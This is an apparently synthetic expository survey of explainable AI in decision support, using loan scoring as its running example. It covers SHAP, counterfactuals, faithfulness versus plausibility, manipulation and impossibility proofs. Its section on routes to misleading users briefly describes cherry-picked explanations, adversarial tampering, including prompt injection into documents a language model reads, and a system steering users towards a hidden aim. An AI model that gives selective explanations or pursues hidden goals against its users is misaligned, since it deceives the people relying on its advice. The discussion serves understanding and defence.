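# AI Decision Support That Cannot Justify Its Outputs: The Limits of Explanation and the Risk of Manipulation

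## What it means to explain, to justify and to manipulate

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or a recommendation while the person makes the decision. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, doctors use them in diagnosis, and some judges see a computed estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many of these systems are now built with machine learning, in which a training procedure derives the rules from past cases instead of developers writing them. Such a system can be accurate even though nobody, including its developers, can fully state why it produced a given output. The field of explainable AI developed in response to this problem, and most of its methods produce a short account of an output for someone who has to act on it. That account can be incomplete or false, and a person who trusts it may follow bad advice more confidently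 than they would have without it.

A bank's loan officer might enter the details of an applicant who earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted on two debts. The system returns a score of 0.8 and recommends refusal. The score is the estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay, and the bank has set the system to recommend refusal above a threshold, say 0.6. The applicant's details come from Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), who use credit scoring as their running example in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. They insist that such a system only recommends, since the officer is free to ignore it, but that the decisions are no less consequential.

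In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) distinguishes two tasks for anyone who receives such a score. They have to understand it, which means knowing the scale and which values are critical, and evaluate it, which means accepting it or substituting their own judgement. They can understand a score of 0.8 in a minute, but evaluating it is much harder because checking it would usually mean redoing the inference that produced it.

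### How a model arrives at a score

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe the usual formal setup. A list of numbers x represents a person, with one number for each recorded attribute, such as age, income or account balance. The model is a function f that turns the list into a single number f(x), and comparing f(x) with a threshold t gives a yes or a no.

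The computation inside f varies greatly in complexity. At its simplest, it may be one line of arithmetic, as in this example from Tajouri and colleagues: score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.3 × credit history − 0.2 × income. Anyone who can read the formula can see that defaults raise the score and income lowers it.

A neural network has no such line. It passes the inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and the last layer turns them into the score. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly runs past borrowers' data through the network, compares each score with what the borrower went on to do, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chooses the weights individually,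 and in general no single weight stands for income or for defaults.

If the bank printed out every weight, the officer could recompute the 0.8 exactly and still not know why two defaults should outweigh a stable job, or whether they should in this applicant's case. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that a bank could hand over its source code, weights and training data and still leave the applicant with nothing she can act on. He observes that nobody expects a judge to supply the firing pattern of the neurons behind a ruling, yet much technical explanation offers something similar. The one-line model is a partial exception because its weights come close to reasons, but even its formula doesn't show who chose the threshold or why they set it there.

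### Three accounts of one refusal

Because the raw numbers don't help users, developers add something for them to read. Often this is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate step produces after the output without changing the model. The bank then runs one program to produce the score and another to explain it, and the explanation can be wrong even when the scoring works properly.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. The officer might read: "Two recent defaults added 0.3 to the risk score, low income added 0.2, and a stable job took off 0.1." These are Tajouri and colleagues' figures, and they follow the form of SHAP, a widely used attribution method:

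f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the model's average output across the dataset, 0.4, and each other φ is the share of one input, so that 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8. SHAP calculates an input's share by averaging the difference it makes when added to each possible combination of the other inputs. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Both methods describe a single case, and an average over all applicants can look quite different. In an example of Górski's, income carries half the weight in general, while credit history decides the case at hand.

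A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. The officer might be told, "Had the applicant earned at least 1,200 euros a month and had no defaults in the past year, the system would have recommended approval." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explanations of this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with a loan refusal as their illustration. They looked for the smallest change that would produce the outcome the person wanted, and they noted that several different changes may do so, so one refusal can have several true counterfactuals.

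Counterfactual explanations are attractive because they sound like advice, and people will treat them as advice. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She calculates that a better-paid job would let her save $5,000 a year, and plans to reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the recommendation will still hold when she is two years older and earns more, and that a balance above $14,000 would do at least as well as exactly $14,000. She has read the counterfactual as a rule, but it guarantees neither assumption because it is a true statement about only one alternative set of inputs.

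The remaining kind of account comes from a language model, the sort of system behind chatbots, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Asked for its reasons, it might write, "I recommend refusal because two recent defaults and an income of 900 euros suggest that she would struggle to keep up the repayments." Many language models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. This kind of account is the easiest to read, and the model can answer follow-up questions. But the model generates the account in the same way as it generates the recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the account matches the model's activations.

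### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many papers confused the two and urged researchers to distinguish them.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the case of an explanation that cites employment stability when the model does not use it. A loan officer would find this plausible because lenders have always cared about steady work. Suppose instead that the model has learned that applications sent at three in the morning tend to end in default. A faithful explanation would have to mention the hour, and the officer would probably think the software was broken. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect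 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads the reasons given for a reoffending score and wrongly believes that they reflect how the model reached it.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by deleting the input that an explanation presents as most important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats the measurement of faithfulness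 as an open problem. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the calculation, so Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful one will ever be found, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation needs to be for a given use.

None of this bears on whether the decision is a good one. Suppose the bank's model takes gender as an input, and the officer reads that the system would have recommended approval had the applicant been a man. Martens and colleagues use nearly the same sentence as an example of an explanation that a bank would prefer not to disclose. The explanation is entirely faithful, and it is useful because it reveals that the recommendation is discriminatory. In many countries, a lender may not use gender in this way.

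### Explanation and justification

A justification gives reasons that show an output to be right or acceptable, whatever process produced it. Miller (2017) likewise argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification accounts for why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Martens and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two questions that an applicant might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first question is about the software, while the second is about the applicant's finances, which a model that works through accurate proxies may not explain.

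Suppose the bank's credit policy rules out loans to anyone whose debts exceed 45 percent of income, and this applicant is over the limit. The officer can give a sound justification for the refusal by citing the policy. But the policy played no part in producing the 0.8, because the model scored her on defaults, income and employment and never computed the ratio. Tajouri and colleagues accept this kind of justification, which may appeal to a norm that had no role in the system's design as long as the outcome complies with it.

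Górski comes close to saying that a sound justification is all a bank customer needs. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the grounds for it. In his view, an applicant should get the facts of her case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and an argument connecting them, all of which she can check and contest.

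Reasons assembled after a decision can hide the real ones. Tajouri and colleagues describe an employer whose software rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The employer says it hires locally to support the community, but this may be cover for keeping out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. American administrative law has a rule against something similar. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and treat later reasons as suspect. In addition, a system that can write a justification for any recommendation will write one for the wrong recommendations too.

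The loan officer can work out the debt ratio from the file, and if the figure is right, the refusal stands however the model came to suggest it. But he cannot check at his desk a claim that applicants like this one tend to default. The worth of that claim depends on the process behind it, so he still needs a faithful explanation.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Reasons also influence people, whether or not the reasons are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, from manipulation, which influences someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weak points in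 how a person makes decisions. Taken together, these accounts describe manipulation as influence that works by hiding its aim or bypassing a person's judgement. Not all sources use the terms in the same way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour, including manipulation, and contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny.

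An assistant that urges the officer to refuse and points to two defaults in the file is persuading him. He can open the file and disagree. If the assistant instead reminds him that colleagues who overrode the score had to answer for it at the next audit, it gives him no information about the applicant and uses his anxiety to influence him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists, among everyday tactics of manipulation, making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on someone else's advice. This tactic is especially relevant to decision-support systems because they exist to have people rely on their advice, and a user manipulated in this way can look much like one who is simply modest about her own judgement when using an accurate system.

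The definition of manipulation is disputed. The encyclopedia's list includes constant nagging, which is not hidden. Philosophers also disagree over whether unintentional influence counts as manipulation.

### Four routes to a misled user

One output usually has several accurate explanations, so the provider can choose a convenient one. A bank embarrassed by the counterfactual about gender can show the applicant a different one, about income, job tenure and the size of the loan. Martens and colleagues also imagine a carmaker that, after its self-driving car crashes, publishes explanations blaming the road and human error and leaves out the delayed braking. Every statement in such an account may be true, but the selection is deceitful, and a reader who sees only the published explanation has nothing to compare it with.

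Someone other than the provider or the user can alter the explanation, such as a broker who wants an application to go through or an intruder with access to the bank's software. Günther and colleagues note that an adversary can manipulate SHAP attributions and that small changes in a person's data can produce a different counterfactual. If the officer rejects recommendations whose reasons look odd, the attacker may only need to make the reasons look ordinary, without changing the score. If a language model writes the advice, an attacker might achieve the same effect by planting a sentence in a document the model reads.

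The system can also pursue a hidden aim. The taxonomy of manipulation in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates stated intents, such as helping or informing, from hidden ones, such as selling a more expensive product, keeping the user engaged or steering towards a particular outcome. A bank's assistant might present itself as a neutral adviser while its instructions favour loans that come with insurance. Someone may have given the system its hidden aim on purpose, or training may have produced it unintentionally because answers that served it scored well. The two cases look the same to the officer. The reasons he reads may each be accurate and still have been put together to support a conclusion he does not know about.

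A wrong answer can also come with convincing reasons when no one has selected anything, tampered with anything or hidden an aim. The model is mistaken about the loan applicant, but its explanation is as fluent as it would have been had the model been right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is about the model's prediction, regardless of whether the prediction is correct or the explanation faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound good over explanations that are true to the model. If so, language models are especially prone to this problem. Most people would hesitate to call the result manipulation, but the loan officer still refuses a creditworthy borrower.

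### Telling good advice from bad

Requiring faithful explanations would not close all four routes. A carefully chosen explanation can be faithful but incomplete, and an honest mistake can be explained faithfully. The officer needs an explanation that looks different to him when the advice is wrong.

Suppose the system is right in four cases out of five, so the officer should put the odds of a correct recommendation at 4 to 1 before reading any explanation. A convincing explanation should multiply those odds by the ratio of how often right recommendations come with convincing reasons to how often wrong ones do. If both figures are 90 percent, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however reassured he feels. If the figures are 90 percent for right recommendations and 30 percent for wrong ones, convincing reasons raise the odds to 12 to 1. Unconvincing reasons then cut the odds to 4 to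 7, and he ought to look into the case himself.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an explainer for a text-reading model highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model works, but people would still make better decisions with them because they would learn to distrust the model's output when punctuation is highlighted.

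Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions measure reliance, which is how often people follow a system's advice, and overreliance, which is how often they follow it when it is wrong. They can also measure error recovery, the share of wrong recommendations that a person rejects in favour of the right answer. When there are only two options, as in approving or refusing a loan, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one, but a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can reject a wrong one and pick another that is also wrong. An explanation that makes people follow all of a system's advice more often may improve the average decision if the system is usually right, but it will also lead them to accept more of the system's errors. An explanation should therefore be judged by whether it helps people tell good advice from bad, so that they reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting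 the right ones.

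## Proofs of what an explanation of one decision can reveal

A loan officer who reads an explanation hopes to learn something about the model that the score alone does not show. He may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the recommendation, or whether the model reacts to an input it should ignore. Several groups of researchers have proved when an explanation of one decision supports such conclusions. Each proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, so how widely it applies depends on what it assumes. Most of the proofs hold even if the bank is honest and its software computes the explanation correctly.

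### How SHAP divides the credit

Many of the proofs deal with SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), adapting a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation needs a value v(J) for each set J of inputs. To obtain it, the software keeps the applicant's own entries for the inputs in J, fills in the rest with entries from other people in the data, and averages the scores that the model gives to these composite applicants. The share of input j is then

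φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of inputs, |J| is the number in J, and the sum runs over every J that leaves out j. The difference on the right is the change in the average score when input j joins the set. The fraction on the left is a weight, equal to the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of J come before j. An input's share is therefore the average change it makes when the inputs become known one at a time in random order.

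Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 using only income and debt, and higher scores are better. The average score is 50, and one applicant scores 20. If the software keeps her income and fills in other people's debts, the average is 40. If it keeps her debt and fills in other people's incomes, the average is 45. Using her income first lowers the average from 50 to 40, a change of −10. Using it after her debt lowers the score from 45 to 20, a change of −25. Income's share is the average of these changes, −17.5. Debt changes the score by −5 when used first and −20 when used second, so its share is −12.5. The shares add up to −30, the gap between her score and the average.

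The officer might want to know how her score would change with a different income, but can't work this out from these two numbers. Taken separately, her income lowers her score by 10 points and her debt lowers it by 5. The combination lowers it by another 15, which SHAP splits equally between them. SHAP would produce the same explanation for a model with no combined effect, in which her income always lowers her score by 17.5 points and her debt always lowers it by 12.5. Yet if she had other people's incomes instead of her own, her score would average 45 under the original model and 37.5 under the alternative.

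Lundberg and Lee argued for this rule by showing that it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares add up to the gap between the score and the average, an input that does not differ from its reference value gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every combination. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the rule is unique only once someone has chosen the value function v, and that this choice matters. The software could fill in a missing debt from any applicant, or only from applicants whose income resembles hers. According to Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, practitioners mostly do the former because it is easier, although it creates composite applicants unlike anyone in the data.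 An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. With 20 inputs, each share requires 524,288 combinations, so the software usually works from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that reruns for the same person and model can produce different top inputs.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

People usually read an attribution to predict something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this as a test between two hypotheses. For example, the user must decide from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls as income grows near the applicant's present income. For each hypothesis, they ask how often the user's rule gives the right answer on the model where it does worst, among the models that fit that hypothesis.

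The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method gives shares that add up to the difference between the score and the average score, as −17.5 and −12.5 add up to −30. With a linear method, if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference point to the applicant.

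For such methods, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance that the user answers "falling" when the score falls, and specificity is the chance of answering "rising" when it rises. In the worst case, a rule that correctly identifies 90 percent of falling scores also labels at least 90 percent of rising scores as falling. The user could then do as well by ignoring the explanation and answering "falling" at random 90 percent of the time.

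Because of linearity, the proof can be followed using a model whose only input is income. Completeness then fixes income's share at the applicant's score minus the average. If she scores 20 and the average is 50, the share is −30. This share doesn't depend on how the score changes near her income. In one model, the score could rise from 20 as her income grows a little, while in another it could fall. Adjusting the scores of people on much higher incomes can make both models average 50, which gives them the same explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any behaviour near the applicant can be paired with any share in this way.

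The construction works only if some of the reference data lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood and the models are flexible enough to change their behaviour where required. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and the common methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly.

So a positive share does not show that increasing an input would raise the score, and a share of zero does not show that the model ignores the input. Researchers have drawn both conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule for cancer trials had no effect on survival.

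Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, which responds to the objection that a bank does not choose the worst possible model. They consider a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, and draw a at random from a normal distribution. For suitable reference data, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

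Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they tested whether attributions could show in which direction to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including LIME and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the model at the applicant's own point and uses no reference data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. They suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a local slope to be a fair guide.

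To find the right answers for these experiments, they moved one input through 20 nearby values and recorded what the network did. An officer with access to the software could do the same. Suppose the score cannot change faster than L points per unit of an input, and he wants to know whether it is flat or moves by at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n queries at random points never raise a false alarm and detect a real change with probability

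1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five queries succeed about 92 percent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several inputs may act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs and a success rate above 90 percent. Their impossibility result for SHAP still holds even with a limit on steepness. Querying works better because it measures what the officer wants to know. However, he has to decide what that is beforehand, and a refused applicant would need the bank's permission to run the model.

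### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues test whether a user can answer a chosen question. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an explanation allows any new conclusion about the model's other predictions. It also covers explanations that the earlier theorem does not, such as counterfactuals.

They begin with what the officer already knows. He might know that the model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants with a series of questions such as "Is income below 1,000 euros?" and gives everyone who ends up in the same group, or leaf, the same score. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions it asks about anyone. Call the set of all models he considers possible F. Once he sees the score of an applicant x₀, he can discard every model that would have scored her differently:

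F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The explanation E lets him discard every remaining model that would have come with a different explanation:

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, but even a useless explanation can meet this condition. For example, the gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere because the score is constant within each leaf. Learning that the gradient is zero excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly through the applicant's data point.

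Günther and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition. They consider n other applicants drawn at random and compare the combinations of scores that the models in F_predict could give them with those that the models in F_explain could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing applicants for whom F_explain allows fewer combinations. If it is uninformative, every combination of scores the officer thought possible for the next hundred applicants before reading the explanation is still possible afterwards. A perfectly faithful explanation can fail this test, and the simplest example is one that just repeats the score.

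The proof for gradients starts with any smooth model g that gives the applicant the right score, and any hundred other applicants. Almost certainly none of them matches her exactly, so some small ball around her contains none of them. The proof replaces g with the bank's actual model f inside a smaller ball and joins the two models smoothly in the region between the balls. The altered model has the correct score and gradient for her but scores the other hundred exactly as g did, so the gradient rules out nothing about their scores.

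But if the officer knows that the model is linear, one score and one gradient determine the whole function. If the function has wiggles, however small, the gradient becomes uninformative again, because a wiggle can slope in any direction.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "income below 1,000 euros and at least one recent default", and the rule's precision, which is the proportion of people fitting the rule who get the same result as the applicant.

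| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness, or any polynomial | both the steepness and how fast it changes have known limits, or the polynomial has bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per input | the model is a tree of known maximum depth |
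| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | the model is a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the function has a known limit on steepness and the bank reports the score at the counterfactual |
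| Nearest counterfactual | | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

An argument like the one about small balls also applies to SHAP, even though SHAP uses the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Her SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for people, real or composite, who share at least one exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of a hundred other applicants in a tiny leaf that contains no such people, score those hundred in any way, and still produce her SHAP values. This holds even for sums of trees with one tree per input, where SHAP recovers each tree's contribution to her score exactly.

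Although an anchor covers a whole region, it shows how the model treats someone else only if its rule has no exceptions. If its precision is 95 percent, the exceptions can lie anywhere in that region, including around every member of any finite group that fits the rule.

An ordinary counterfactual describes only one alternative set of inputs. The nearest counterfactual reveals more, because any smaller change would leave the recommendation the same. It shows an applicant which changes would not be enough, but not whether she would be approved if she exceeds the target. Günther and colleagues add that practical software finds counterfactuals by heuristic search, so it cannot guarantee that they are the nearest.

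The positive results are weaker than the word "informative" suggests. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. If the officer knows one applicant's score, such a tree could still give any scores to seven others. A counterfactual fixes the score at another leaf, which reduces the seven to six. This rules out some possibilities, which is all the definition requires, but it is hard to see how the officer would use the knowledge. Günther and colleagues accept this and describe informativeness as necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation.

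### Two inputs that carry the same information

A different problem arises when inputs overlap. Suppose the bank's file lists an applicant's annual income and her monthly salary, which is always a twelfth of it. One model uses only the annual income and another only the salary, but they give every applicant the same score. The bank could have obtained either model by starting the same training procedure from different random numbers.

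Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever that model's attribution does. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model. It is complete if it puts one input of every pair above the other, with no ties. Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.

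A complete ranking must place either annual income or monthly salary first. Suppose it places annual income first. Because the ranking is stable, it must also place annual income first for the model that uses only monthly salary, which is unfaithful to that model. If it places monthly salary first instead, the same contradiction arises for the model that uses only annual income.

The argument requires two versions of the model that rank the inputs in opposite orders. For such versions to turn up in practice, the inputs have to be similarly useful as well as correlated. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a standard breast cancer dataset. The order of two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 differed between models 48 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, the figure was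 2 percent. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, they found correlated inputs but no pairs whose order was unstable. For example, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age counted for about three times as much.

Caraker and colleagues state the theorem for rankings of overall importance, averaged over many people. The same contradiction arises for a single applicant if her inputs rank differently in two versions of the model. They illustrate this by simulating 10,000 loan applications, in which five of the inputs were related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models, and for 43.2 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the bank used.

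Such a reason can still be true. If the bank uses the model that uses annual income, then annual income drove the score, and an explanation that names it is faithful. But the choice of annual income over salary is not a fact about the applicant, and the reason may change when the model is retrained. A dishonest provider could also train the model many times and keep the version that gives the most convenient reasons.

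Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting a tie when the average does not separate two inputs. In their simulation, this made the main reason stable for every applicant. But the bank still makes its recommendation with one model, and the average only shows which inputs models of that kind tend to use. An officer who reads "income and salary matter equally" may therefore be misinformed about the model he is using, even though he has learned something reliable about the data.

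### How far the proofs reach

Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to later work. Their main theorems also assume that inputs vary continuously, so that two applicants almost never share an exact value. The proof for SHAP depends on nobody in the sample sharing any value with the applicant, but real credit files contain categories, such as type of employment, in which thousands of people share a value. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume continuous inputs, but they expect their argument to hold for inputs with more than a few distinct values.

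Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a flexible enough model can fit each one with a change in a tiny region. Bank officers could compare thousands of cases and still be unable to rule out any pattern of scores for the next group of applicants.

SHAP values can be more reliable for the broader question of whether a model needs an input at all. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study the common practice of averaging the size of an input's SHAP values over a dataset and discarding the input if the average is close to zero. They construct a model with two inputs whose data lie on a ring. The SHAP value of one input is zero at every point on the ring, even though the model depends on it, because SHAP also runs the model on composite points away from the ring, where they chose the model's values so that the contributions cancel.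 They prove that a small average does justify discarding the input if the analyst first shuffles each column of the data separately, so that the calculation covers those points too. This result does not establish how the model would respond to a change in one applicant's income.

The most important restriction is that Günther and colleagues consider only what can be concluded with certainty. They count a model as possible if it fits the evidence, however odd it is. An officer who has reason to think that trained models are usually smooth can treat the odd ones as unlikely, and for him a gradient may well change the probabilities. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to future research. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this restriction matters, since gradients and LIME sometimes did well on tabular data, where the networks may have been fairly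 smooth. The experiments provide no similar support for SHAP.

The theorems also concern what the model would do with other inputs, not whether it is right about this applicant. Even an uninformative explanation could help an officer catch errors, as random highlights do in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment.

### Supplying the missing information

If explanations fail because the model might do anything on inputs other than the applicant's, the provider can state limits on how it behaves there. Günther and colleagues prove that this approach works for gradients. The provider reports the gradient at the applicant's input, a radius r, and a number δ, and guarantees that within the radius the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance moved. With this guarantee, the gradient is informative even if the model could otherwise be any smooth function with limited steepness.

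Their proof shows that, within the radius, the true change in an applicant's score differs from the change the gradient predicts by at most δ/2 times the square of the distance. Suppose she scores 58 and needs 60. The bank reports that her score rises by one point for each extra 100 euros of monthly income, and that within 500 euros this slope changes by no more than 0.2 for every 100 euros. A raise of 300 euros should then add three points, plus or minus 0.9, so she reaches at least 60.1 if nothing else in her file has changed. If the bank had reported only the gradient, she could not have ruled out that the same raise would lower her score.

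A limit on steepness can do the same for a counterfactual. Suppose the bank that told the applicant to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000 adds that $14,000 would give her a score of 66, that it approves scores of 60 or more, and that the score never changes by more than one point per $500. Any balance from $11,000 to $17,000 would then be enough if her other details stayed the same, so she would learn that the bank had asked her to save at least $3,000 more than she needed.

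The alternative is to restrict the model, for instance to a shallow decision tree, and tell users about the restriction. Günther and colleagues stress that users have to know about it, because a model's simplicity does not make its explanations informative to someone who thinks the model might be complicated.

Finding true limits for a large neural network can be difficult. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) present a method for certifying the stability of any attribution from a modest number of samples, without knowing how the model works. The method's guarantees are probabilistic, and the researchers tested it on vision and language tasks, so it does not directly supply the r and δ that a loan applicant would need. She would also have to trust the bank's figures, because checking them requires access to the model.

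## Comparisons of rival explanations for the same decision

The proofs deal with what a reader can learn from one correctly computed explanation. Several groups of researchers have instead explained the same decision in different ways and measured how much the explanations differ. Their comparisons show how much choice of explanation a provider has, but not how often providers misuse it.

### How far the stated reasons change

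*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares rival explanations for the same decisions on five public datasets with 8 to 30 inputs each. The models predicted income, credit risk, diabetes progression and whether a breast tumour was malignant.

They first varied the explanation method. They trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained one of its predictions with four attribution methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while another method, which derives its attributions from counterfactuals, attributed the largest share to capital gains.

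A provider that has settled on one method still has to choose its settings. LIME's output depends on how many altered copies of the applicant's data it makes and how close they are to the original. A counterfactual depends on how the software measures the size of a change. In German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. SHAP's output depends on the reference data, which are the people whose entries fill in for missing inputs. In an invented dataset with two groups, comparing a person with everyone instead of only her own group shifted almost all the importance SHAP assigned from one input to another.

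They then applied the same explanation method to different models. On the diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 percent of their predictions, yet SHAP could give different reasons for each model's prediction even when both predictions for a patient were the same. On the credit data, they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant under one model and tested them on a second model that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals also changed the second model's decision.

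In another comparison, they trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96 percent of the time, while the second had nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, which should worry anyone who hopes to catch bad advice by reading the reasons given for it.

These are individual cases, and Bordt and colleagues give no average rate of disagreement. They note that two methods sometimes produce very similar attributions for the same person.

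In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) took one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset with 14 inputs and ran a range of counterfactual programs to find changes that would have led to approval. One program changed only the entry for other investments, and another changed only the entry for a bank account. A third changed all 14 inputs, including the applicant's sex, and a fourth found no answer. A provider could bring any of the inputs into the explanation by switching programs.

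*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) reports a larger study that also used SHAP. It made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, each between the explanations of two models that made the same prediction. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two explanations put the inputs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of comparisons. Explanations agreed far more between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a set of decision trees and a linear formula. Trees can represent combined effects, such as education mattering more for people with long experience, while a linear formula has to spread such an effect over separate inputs. The 35.4 percent figure may overstate the disagreement a reader would notice, because rank correlation also falls when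 unimportant inputs swap places.

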